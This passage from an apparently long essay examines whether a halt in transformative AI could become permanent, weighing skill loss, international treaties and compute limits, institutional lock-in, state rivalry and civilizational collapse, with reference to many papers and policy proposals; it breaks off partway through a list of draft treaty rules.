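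Acemoglu and colleagues also describe ways to avoid a collapse of general knowledge. If people share general knowledge more widely, they can use more accurate AI without causing a collapse. A regulator could also suppress AI advice until knowledge recovered and then permanently limit the accuracy of that advice, but only if the regulator acted before knowledge fell too low for people to rebuild without AI. If AI produces any general knowledge of its own, knowledge can't collapse completely, though it might still settle at a low level.

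AI already produces such knowledge in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI cannot do this, and points out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to rewards, although the main result depends on it. A value above 4 would be very high, because even at 4, halving the reward for studying would cut study to a sixteenth. Professions with compulsory training would respond much less than that, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge for medicine.

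Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead that each generation in the model chooses separately, with no overlap between old and young. Real experts usually work alongside their successors for decades, and some teach even when it doesn't pay. That would slow a collapse and might prevent it, but only while companies keep hiring beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate junior jobs, so novices no longer learn tacit skills from experts. A field could then look healthy for a generation, with its experts more productive than ever, even though it had nobody to replace them.

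### Signs of skill loss so far

The best field evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Within months of its arrival, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

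Beginners who rely on AI may never gain expertise. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write their code, so the outcome depends partly on how people use AI.

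Public knowledge-sharing has also fallen. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues link lower activity there to people asking AI instead. This resembles the mechanism in their model, since an answer on the site helps thousands of later readers but earns its writer almost nothing. However, the decline is in how much people post, which doesn't measure how much they know.

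All of this evidence covers months or a few years, and none of it concerns the people who design AI systems or run chip plants. It makes a gradual loss of ordinary professional skill believable. It offers little basis for judging whether such a loss would continue for generations, and no sign that people could not relearn the skills if they had a reason to.

### What would survive

An abandoned AI industry would leave more behind than the Manhattan Project did. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training and can be copied exactly. Soviet engineers had to build a working bomb from a description, whereas engineers who found an old model would have the original. They would need only a suitable computer to run it, and they could experiment on it as much as they liked.

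Somebody would have to keep moving the files to new storage and maintain software that can run them, which a single large library could do. People could not learn from the files how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips, or which promising ideas had already failed. But AI developers can relearn much of this by trial and error. A programmer can train a small model in an afternoon, see what went wrong and try again, whereas nuclear tests are rare and expensive.

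The old models could also teach. Unlike a manual, a language model can answer a confused reader's questions and do some of the work. If AI levelled off at its present standard, each new generation would have a tutor in programming, mathematics and machine learning, so losing human teachers in these subjects would matter much less than it did for net-makers in Tasmania.

The tutor would be less useful in the factory, because language models learn mainly from what people have put into words, and much of the skill there is tacit. Engineers making one warhead found no instrument as good as the human eye for telling when a metal surface was clean enough to bond. A model trained on the factory's documents would not have learned to make that judgment, although engineers could record far more of such work, on video and with sensors, before the last experts retired.

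AI may also preserve rare knowledge poorly. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* warns that language models tend to produce output close to what was typical in their training data, so they may be worst at passing on the unusual details that specialists need. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use another theoretical model to show that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one subject. To preserve its expertise, a society would do better to keep specialised models and some human specialists than to rely on one general assistant.

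Rebuilding is also easier when people know the goal is possible. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons tried to design a bomb from unclassified material. They had a credible design after about three years of part-time work, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They didn't have to build it, so they avoided the crucibles and explosive castings that had delayed the British. But they also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the first designers did not.

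This advantage would help a later generation only up to the level where progress had stopped. People who had lost the skills would know that AI as good as the old models was possible, because they would still have those models. They would have no such proof for transformative AI, because nobody would ever have built it.

### Impossible or only slow

No large industrial society in the documented cases tried for decades to recover a technology and failed because it had lost the skill. Rebuilding a technology took about as long as inventing it, or somewhat longer. A few decades seems a reasonable guess for rebuilding the whole chain behind advanced AI, from the mirrors in chipmaking machines to training runs.

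A delay of a few decades can still turn into centuries, because people are more likely to abandon a long project than a short one. Suppose someone begins a serious attempt to rebuild once a century on average, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of losing its funding each year. If rebuilding takes 10 years, about 60 percent of attempts succeed, and the average wait for a successful one to begin is about 170 years. If it takes 30 years, only about 21 percent succeed, and the average wait is about 470 years. If it takes 50 years, fewer than 8 percent succeed, and the average wait is about 1,300 years.

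Even if expertise is lost, an attempt to build advanced AI eventually succeeds unless people stop trying or the chance of success keeps shrinking towards zero. Lost expertise could contribute to either, since a project that looks hopelessly long attracts fewer supporters. But a rich society that wanted advanced AI could pay people to relearn the skills, as several countries did to build nuclear weapons. Lost expertise would therefore make a plateau permanent only if something else kept that society from trying, most obviously a government ban.

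## The case that institutions can hold AI back indefinitely

A government that bans a technology can later repeal the ban. To last for centuries, a ban that keeps AI from transforming the world would need institutional lock-in, meaning that laws, organizations or interests make the ban very hard to reverse.

Four arrangements might hold AI back indefinitely: an international treaty with inspections, a world authority strong enough to forbid AI everywhere, professions and firms that keep AI out of their work, and a taboo that each generation teaches the next. These can overlap, and a taboo might later sustain a plateau that began with a treaty.

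### How restraint could reinforce itself

A treaty would probably control computer chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments track the compute AI developers use, cap it for both training and operation, and have manufacturers build the caps into AI chips. Because only a handful of companies make these chips, inspectors would have few factories to watch.

Such a treaty could become easier to maintain over time. The inspection agency would gain staff, a budget and a reason to defend its work. Investors would move their money elsewhere, so fewer companies would lobby for repeal, and young engineers would train for other fields.

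Governments might also keep the treaty willingly. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, compares restraint to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In one example, two countries could each race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your own country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

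Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at v, a world they share at (1 + v)/2, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9(1 + v)/2. Holding back is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so even a country that strongly dislikes its rival would keep the treaty. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because rushing is worth 0.5, which is always more than the 0.4v it would get from holding back.

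This bargain depends on people's fear of AI. If people believed that rushing carried only a 15 percent risk of extinction, with the other figures unchanged, a country would keep the treaty only if v were above about 0.89, meaning it was almost indifferent about which side led the world. Under a successful treaty, there would be no AI disasters to remind people of the danger, so each generation might fear AI less than the one before.

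A world authority could entrench itself more directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution does not need to be perfectly stable from the start. Its rulers could first invest enough to keep it going for a few decades, then use that time to make it last a few hundred years, and so on. The paper assumes that the institution has artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Rulers without AGI would have weaker tools, but they could still disarm their rivals and choose their successors.

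Professions could hold AI back without a treaty. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, doctors earn more than they would if they competed with machines, and they can spend some of the difference on defending the law. Firms that have organized their work around human staff have similar reasons to resist change.

A taboo needs the least formal enforcement. Children learn that building thinking machines is wrong, the few who doubt it stay out of the relevant professions, and after several generations nobody remembers what AI might have offered. But if a later generation stops believing in the taboo, there may be nothing else to stop it from building AI.

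### Rivalry between states

Competition between states works against all four arrangements. An isolated society that rejects a useful machine is merely poorer for it. But if the society has rivals, one of them may adopt the machine, grow richer or better armed, and conquer it or draw away its allies and best workers. The states that remain powerful are therefore mostly those that adopted useful technologies, whether or not their citizens liked the results.

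Rivalry already shapes the debate about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei also thinks that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But a lead gives a country time only until its rival catches up, so it might allow a pause of months or years but not of centuries.

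A single world authority would remove this pressure, because no outside army could defeat it and its citizens would have no richer neighbours to envy. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

A single authority would reduce the number of governments that could end the plateau. Suppose 20 states can build transformative AI, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of breaking a treaty against it. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 18 percent a year, so the treaty would last between five and six years on average, unless the other states could stop the violator. A single authority with the same 1 percent chance per year of lifting its ban would keep it for a century on average.

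However, rivalry would continue inside a world state. Provinces, ministries and political factions could gain an advantage from a secret AI project, and any of them might one day take over the government that enforces the ban.

### Bostrom's four challenges

Bostrom considered permanent relinquishment unlikely because anyone who proposes it as an explanation for a plateau has to answer four questions:

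- How does enough unwillingness arise to overcome the present drive to innovate?
- How does the decision take effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement can continue the research?
- How does the policy survive for tens of thousands of years or longer?
- How does all this happen without causes that would themselves transform the human condition?

He was asking about every technology that might lead to posthumanity. A society that renounced only transformative AI would give up much less and could keep improving its medicine, energy and transport.

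### Finding the will

Countries can make enormous efforts when they are frightened. Carlsmith takes the example of the Second World War from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a halt to frontier AI. The Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Carlsmith calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint, but expects it could change drastically as AI affects more people's lives.

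The war lasted six years, though, and people could see the enemy. Holding AI back for centuries would take much less effort in any one year, but people would have to keep it up long after the original alarm had passed. The alarm might also come too late, because the best evidence that AI is dangerous would come from very capable systems, and by the time those exist, a transition may be close.

A society can also stop building a technology without making a grand decision to do so. American regulators approved no construction of new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. Costs, safety rules and public opposition had made reactors unattractive, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Ordinary regulation might likewise stifle AI for a long time while life elsewhere kept improving, without any need for a police state.

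AI is harder to hold back than nuclear power because software crosses borders easily and the possible profits are larger. The nuclear example also covers only a few decades in one country, while others kept building reactors. But it shows that people can leave a valuable technology largely undeveloped for a generation without rejecting technology in general.

### Reaching every country

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. Large data centres are hard to hide. If a member expelled the inspectors, the others could threaten to attack its data centres. Carlsmith suggests building approved centres in places where they would be easy to attack.

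Research on better algorithms is much harder to police because it needs less equipment. Better algorithms would also gradually weaken any limit on compute. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years, violating a convention that had no effective way to verify compliance. Carlsmith warns that if governments can't verify that their rivals have stopped AI research, they may all continue it in secret, even if each would prefer that nobody did.

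An underground group would face more obstacles than a state. It would have to invent something nobody had ever built, using smuggled chips and without recruiting openly. A ban that begins before anyone has built transformative AI therefore has an advantage over efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

A permanent ban is simpler to run than a temporary pause in one respect, because inspectors don't have to judge new designs. If a treaty allows new systems once they are safe, international inspectors have to study the most advanced designs in detail, and governments will fear that the inspectors might pass them to rivals. But Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to join a treaty with no plan for approving safe systems.

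### Lasting for millennia

Any lasting ban depends on people not yet born. Suppose each generation, about every 30 years, must renew it. The ban would then need about a 96 percent chance of renewal each time to have an even chance of lasting 500 years, and about 99.8 percent to have an even chance of lasting 10,000.

Finnveden and colleagues describe four reasons governments have been unstable in the past and argue that each could matter much less in the future.

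| Source of instability | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders and new generations hold different views | An end to ageing, or AI officials |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A halt to research, or the completion of all major inventions |
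| Rebellion | Security forces launch a coup or refuse to stop one | AI in place of human supporters, and overwhelming force |

A world on a plateau could remove the threat of foreign intervention without advanced AI by forming a world government, which requires agreement or conquest but no new invention. Finnveden and colleagues note that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence that there will never be one. Keeping it together would be harder, and if it split in a civil war, foreign rivals would exist again.

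The effect of ageing is uncertain. Caplan considered leadership succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most lose power for other reasons. In democracies, new generations would still steadily replace older voters. Doctors might one day end ageing without AI, but even people who never grew old could change their minds over several centuries.

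Stopping all research would prevent new technology from undermining the ban. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization with AGI could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. A society without AGI could choose stagnation too, but it would have to give up new medicines and better crops as well as AI, so many more people would have reason to object. If it stopped only AI research, other inventions would keep changing how people live and what they believe, and some would make the ban harder to enforce.

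Rebellion is the hardest threat to remove without AI. Every government so far has relied on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse its orders. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could end this dependence by automating its essential functions with AGI systems aligned with its goals. A plateau world by definition has no such AI in widespread use, so its rulers would always need human supporters.

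### Whether weaker AI would be enough

Finnveden and colleagues write that AI "substantially subhuman in some areas," or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability, even without AGI. If so, the rulers of a plateau world could use AI that falls well short of transforming the world to lock in their ban.

AI of this kind could do part of the job. Computers can already preserve a rule exactly by storing many copies and correcting any that become corrupted. If five copies of a record each have an independent 10 percent chance of error at a given position, the chance that most are wrong there is less than 1 percent. An archived language model could also answer questions about how the founders would have applied the ban to a new device. But identical models tend to make the same mistakes, so majority voting protects data much better than it protects judgment.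 Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, which would help only to the extent that their errors differed.

Weaker AI would be most useful for surveillance. Language models can read messages and purchase records far more cheaply than officials can, so a small police force could search the whole world for secret laboratories. The models could not arrest anyone, guard a prison or repair the data centres they run on. The people who did those jobs could still refuse, or take part in a coup.

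Rulers would also have to trust the AI. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling each other. They expect enough time and effort could solve this problem, but a regime that had banned AI research might never solve it.

So weaker AI would probably prolong a plateau without making it permanent. It would help rulers find violators and preserve their doctrine, but they would still be vulnerable to their own supporters.

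Finnveden and colleagues also argue for eventual lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state it will never leave, it will enter one sooner or later. On a plateau, though, a transition might come first. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent for lock-in and 0.5 percent for a transition, lock-in comes first only one time in six. Even then, the plateau becomes permanent only if the locked-in regime opposes transformative AI, since a regime with other goals might build it.

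### Enforcement that would transform the world

Bostrom's last question poses the biggest problem for a permanent ban. He gives mind control and an intensive global surveillance system that steers human development as examples of tools that might defeat their own purpose. Either could change human life so much that the result would no longer count as a plateau.

AI enforcement raises the same problem. If a world authority replaced its soldiers and officials with loyal machines, AI would become the basis of a new political order covering all of humanity. That might well meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which allows for a change driven by surveillance or autonomous weapons, and so end the plateau the authority was trying to preserve.

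Enforcement therefore has to be strong enough to stop every serious AI project but too weak to remake society. Inspecting chip factories clearly wouldn't remake society, but making sure that nobody anywhere is working on better algorithms might. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance this would take "quickly becomes extremely scary," even with AI that protects privacy.

An AI plateau can avoid this difficulty in one way that Bostrom's plateau cannot. A regime might keep people obedient with drugs or genetic modification, or keep its founders alive indefinitely, without using transformative AI. Human life might then count as posthuman in Bostrom's sense, which would end his plateau but not the AI plateau.

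### Slow adoption without a ban

Institutions could delay AI's effects for decades without anyone banning it, however quickly the technology improved. Capable systems could be on sale while hospitals waited for insurers to approve them, insurers waited for the courts to settle who was liable, and firms kept procedures designed for human staff.

But even slow adoption adds up. Suppose 1 percent of the organizations that have not yet rebuilt their work around AI do so each year. Half would have done so after 69 years, and 99 percent after about 460. To keep the share below 10 percent for 500 years, the yearly rate would have to stay around 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000 of the remaining organizations.

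Most obstacles to adoption are temporary. Staff retire, and people who grew up with AI replace them. Courts eventually decide the liability cases. New firms design their work around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones. For adoption to stop permanently, somebody would have to create new obstacles as fast as the old ones disappeared. Licensing boards might, for instance, extend their rules to every new use of AI. That would amount to a ban, and rival countries could weaken it as they could any other.

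Institutional resistance would also have to cover every field where AI could transform the world. Many professions have the power to protect their own work, but none can block AI everywhere. For example, doctors and lawyers might keep AI out of clinics and courtrooms for centuries while it transformed the world through energy research or weapons.

### How long advocates want restraint to last

Few people who want to restrain AI want to do so forever. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book behind the website If Anyone Builds It, expect that eventually researchers would find much more efficient ways to build AI or a rogue group would get around a ban. They hope to prevent superintelligence for several decades, until biotechnology has produced people clever enough to build it safely. In theory, they write, humanity could stay at its present level forever, but they guess that this would take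 "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities," and they would consider it a poor choice even without such control.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets no fixed period for holding AI back. It proposes preventing AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence until people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to manage it. Humanity might then choose to build it. In the meantime, Aguirre wants "Tool AI" that would revolutionize medicine and accelerate scientific discovery. If these tools worked as well as Aguirre hopes, they might cause a transition by themselves.

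In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, but they expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no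 limits. Even strict limits of this kind might not stop AI from transforming the world, because AI only slightly more capable than people could be enough to do so.

Amodei's plan is the least restrictive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast." The second essay outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development.

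Carlsmith supports restraint but doubts that it could last for decades, mainly because of secret algorithmic research. Carlsmith also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that it is not a real option because restraint will always be too imperfect.

Carlsmith's reasoning about the downsides of waiting also implies a limit on how long to wait. While people wait for superintelligence, they remain exposed to other dangers that it might remove. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent, and the average person's yearly chance of dying at 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would eliminate these risks, waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the danger from AI by more each year than the yearly risk it prolongs. A danger that starts at 50 percent can fall by 0.75 percentage points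 a year for at most 67 years, or by 0.1 points a year for at most 500. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would remove the other risks could justify a longer wait.

None of these proposals aims at a permanent plateau, so such a plateau is more likely to begin as a temporary halt that nobody manages to lift. Carlsmith notes that some advocates would keep a halt in place until there is formal proof, or an extremely thorough consensus, that further development is safe. If nobody can ever meet that standard, the halt will never end. By the time people realized this, the AI industry might have disappeared, the inspectorate would have its own interests to protect, and most citizens might regard the halt as normal. As a precaution, Carlsmith suggests a sunset clause, which would force governments to decide again at a fixed date whether to continue the halt.

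## The case that a plateau would end in collapse

An AI plateau could also end because civilization breaks down. People who expect this think a society must keep advancing to support itself and will eventually fall if it stops. Survivors might then have to rebuild industry, or even farming, before anyone could try again to build transformative AI.

### Why growth cannot continue for 10,000 years

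Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that the economic growth people now consider normal can only be a brief episode. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

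Some readers objected that people can become richer without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replied by imagining that every atom in the galaxy was a person enjoying a perfect year, in which each second was worth as much as the world now produces annually. Growth of 2 percent a year would pass even that level in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years, though he doesn't call this argument a mathematical proof.

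Karnofsky's argument rules out permanent growth at today's rate, but it gives no reason to think that a society without growth would collapse. Growth could slow down, speed up until it reached physical limits, or end in a disaster. Only the disaster would be a collapse, and a slowdown could lead to a plateau. An economy that doesn't grow never reaches those limits, and one that grows by 0.1 percent a year would take about 160,000 years to multiply by 10^70.

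### Tainter and the rising cost of solving problems

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, the anthropologist Tainter (2006) gives a reason why a society could become unable to maintain even a plateau. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, rules and technologies, which they must then maintain every year. They usually start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, so later ones need more or achieve less. Eventually, added complexity can take more resources than its benefits justify. A society in that position has few reserves for the next crisis and may collapse, which Tainter defines as rapidly losing an established level of complexity.

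Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. Farm taxes barely covered its ordinary expenses, so in AD 64 Nero reduced the silver in the main coin from 98 to 93 percent to help pay for a war and for rebuilding Rome after a fire. Later emperors cut the silver much further, and two centuries after Nero the currency was worthless. After the invasions and civil wars of the third century, Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army and enlarged the government. This brought in no new wealth, and the taxes that paid for it drove peasants off their land. The government came to depend on Germanic troops, and when it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy in 476.

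Two other cases ended differently. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire lost its richest provinces. It halved its soldiers' pay twice, then gave them land to live on, and it simplified its administration. It survived and nearly doubled in size after 840. Western European states, by contrast, sustained ever more complex wars, first with resources from their colonies and later with fossil fuels.

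A society on a plateau could try to simplify or to find new sources of energy. When the Byzantine Empire simplified, its cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. A modern society that simplified so drastically would no longer be an advanced civilization, though milder cuts might be enough. New energy sources look more promising, and *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter 1995) includes them among the solutions. A society that stopped advancing only in AI could still develop better reactors or solar panels, so it would be safer than one in which all technology stagnated.

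Tainter's modern evidence shows that progress is becoming more expensive, but not that its costs exceed its benefits. In the United States, life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health care fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. But that ratio falls whenever the share grows substantially, because doubling the share can't double life expectancy. The extra years of life may still have been worth the money.

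Even if Tainter is right, a collapse could take a long time to arrive. More than 400 years passed between Nero's debasement of the coinage and the fall of the last western emperor.

### How long industrial civilization might last

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) compares economic growth since 1700 to a tumour that eventually kills its host. Naudé gives several estimates of how much time is left, based on very different assumptions.

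| Time left | What would end | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| About 873 years, with even odds | Humanity | People alive now are typical of everyone who will ever live, and births stay at 134 million a year |
| About 3,500 years, with even odds | Humanity | The same, except that the population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and then stays level |
| 8 to 13,000 years, with 95 percent probability | Industrial civilization | The present is a random moment in an era that began in 1700 |
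| About 400 years | Growth in energy use, at the latest | Energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year until its waste heat boils the oceans |
| About 26 years after superintelligence arrives | Growth in energy use, at the latest | The economy grows by 35 percent a year and energy use keeps pace |

The two longest estimates for humanity use the Doomsday Argument. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If someone alive today is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, there is an even chance that at least half of those births have already happened. In that case, at most 117 billion people are still to be born, which would take no more than 873 years at the present birth rate. Critics such as Ken Olum reply that a person is more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time and has many members, which counts against an early end.

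The estimate for industrial civilization comes from the physicist Richard Gott's version of this reasoning. If the present is a random moment in the industrial era, it has a 95 percent chance of falling outside the first and last 2.5 percent. The 326 years since 1700 would then be between one-fortieth and thirty-nine fortieths of the era's total length. That range is too wide to be much use, but the same assumption gives industrial civilization about a 40 percent chance of lasting another 500 years. The calculation doesn't specify how the era would end, so it is as consistent with a transition as with a collapse.

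The heat estimates depend on growth in energy use. People use about 18 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, within 400 years it would produce more heat than the Earth absorbs from sunlight. According to UC San Diego, the physicist Tom Murphy, whose work Naudé draws on, meant only to show that such growth has to stop and does not consider this a realistic prediction. If energy use stayed at 18 terawatts, its heat would stay at about 0.015 percent of the absorbed sunlight. The estimate of 26 years does not apply to a plateau, because the superintelligence would already have ended it.

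Naudé also argues that modern economies can't safely stop growing, because without growth they couldn't pay the interest on their ever larger debts and their banks would fail. But lenders can write off debts or charge less interest. Even a severe banking crisis would leave the farms, factories and engineers in place.

### Collapse without growth

Using up resources is a bigger danger for a society that has stopped growing. Naudé cites a Global Footprint Network estimate that people consume 1.7 times as much as nature renews each year. If that is roughly right, consumption would run down soils, forests and fisheries even if it stayed at its present level.

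Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilization uses a fixed amount of its resources each year and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a recovery period, usually of several decades, it starts again with part of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, and the most fragile collapsed about ten times on average. The only two that never collapsed had no depletion and no disasters.

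These results largely follow from numbers that the researchers chose to fit each story and did not measure. One civilization starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it should run out after about 692 years. In the simulations, its first collapse came after 689 years on average. Oddly, the researchers describe the future with the fastest depletion as having a low impact on its environment. In the model, technology also has no effect on how quickly a civilization uses resources, so no civilization can invent its way out of a shortage.

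The simulations therefore can't show how likely a collapse is. They are more useful for showing what matters if resources are limited. In six of the seven fragile futures, the biggest influences were how fast the civilization used its resources and how much of them it regained after a collapse.

### Why an endless cycle is unlikely

Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, and other societies survived. Nuclear war or the failure of a closely connected world economy might bring down every advanced society at once, but survivors could eventually rebuild.

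For civilization to keep collapsing and recovering forever, the cause could not be bad luck, which some civilizations would escape, or a problem that people had a realistic chance of solving. It also could not kill everyone, so Bostrom concludes that it would have to be a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", like a thermostat. To prevent transformative AI, it would also have to cause each collapse before anyone built the technology.

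Resource depletion could cause repeated collapses, since each civilization could use up resources that the next one needed. But depletion would be unlikely to keep a cycle of collapse and rebuilding going indefinitely. Either people would learn to live on renewable resources, or too little would remain to rebuild an industrial society that could collapse again. Bostrom expects any such cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilization or posthumanity.

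### Rebuilding farming and industry

A collapse could destroy much more than the specialist skills that might fade on a plateau. Baum and colleagues still think farming would probably survive or return, because many survivors would know that it works and would have crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. They are much less sure about industry, and tentatively judge that if people lost it, they would have about an even chance of ever regaining it.

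There is little historical evidence on whether people would industrialize again after a collapse. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people would invent it again in a suitable climate. Industrialization began only once, in Britain, about 10,000 years later. It then spread so quickly that no other society had time to develop it independently, as the researcher Rodriguez notes in a draft from 2019 and 2020. Some historians think Song China came close in the eleventh century, when it had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. Others think industrialization in Britain depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a scientific culture.

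Survivors would have several advantages over the first industrial societies. Libraries would still hold instructions for purifying water, making fertilizer and generating electricity, and the ruins would show that industry was possible. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway stores more than a million seed samples. But Blanco and colleagues warn that later generations might not understand what their ancestors had left. Baum and colleagues likewise think industry would be most likely to return soon after a collapse, while people still remembered some of how it worked.

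Fuel would be harder to replace because people have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Survivors could use rivers and wind for power, and cities would be full of refined metal. Baum and colleagues expect each new civilization to be smaller than the last, mainly because of the lost fossil fuels, but they have little confidence in this forecast.

Rodriguez estimates that leftover materials and knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the original development. People starting again from hunting and gathering would need 100 to 3,700 years to recover in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 in a pessimistic one. Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent, far above the even odds that Baum and colleagues suggest. But this figure assumes that, given enough time, people would recover unless a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact wiped them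 out first. It leaves out the possibility that industry would never return because cheap fuel was gone. Rodriguez has since come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### How long collapses could delay a transition

A single collapse could delay transformative AI for centuries. Survivors who had lost industry would first have to rebuild it, and getting from early factories to today's AI originally took more than 250 years. The survivors might go faster with old textbooks, or slower without cheap coal.

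Repeated collapses could extend the delay to thousands of years. Suppose each industrial civilization has a 10 percent chance of building transformative AI before it collapses, and survivors rebuild industry 97 percent of the time. About a quarter of such histories would continue after ten collapses, but only about one in a thousand would continue after fifty. If each cycle took 1,000 years, the average history would last about 8,000 years, and 79 percent would end in transformative AI.

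If the odds of rebuilding after a collapse were even, only 18 percent of cases would end in a transition. In most of the rest, people would fail to regain industry after the first or second collapse. The survivors might farm for thousands of years, but they would no longer be on a plateau, because advanced civilization would be gone. Collapse is therefore much more likely to prevent transformative AI permanently through one failed recovery than through an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding.

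## How fast technical progress weakens a limit on AI training

A ban on training advanced AI could fail even if everyone obeyed it. Most proposed bans limit how much compute a developer may use, but algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. A limit that rules out transformative AI today might allow it in ten years. People who expect progress to end any plateau think this will eventually happen, so those who think institutions can hold AI back need a way to prevent it. The difficulty of doing so depends on how quickly the limit weakens.

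### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, first published in November 2025, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. It counts compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and has four main rules:

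- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with more than 10^22 FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check that it uses only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips must be in a monitored facility.
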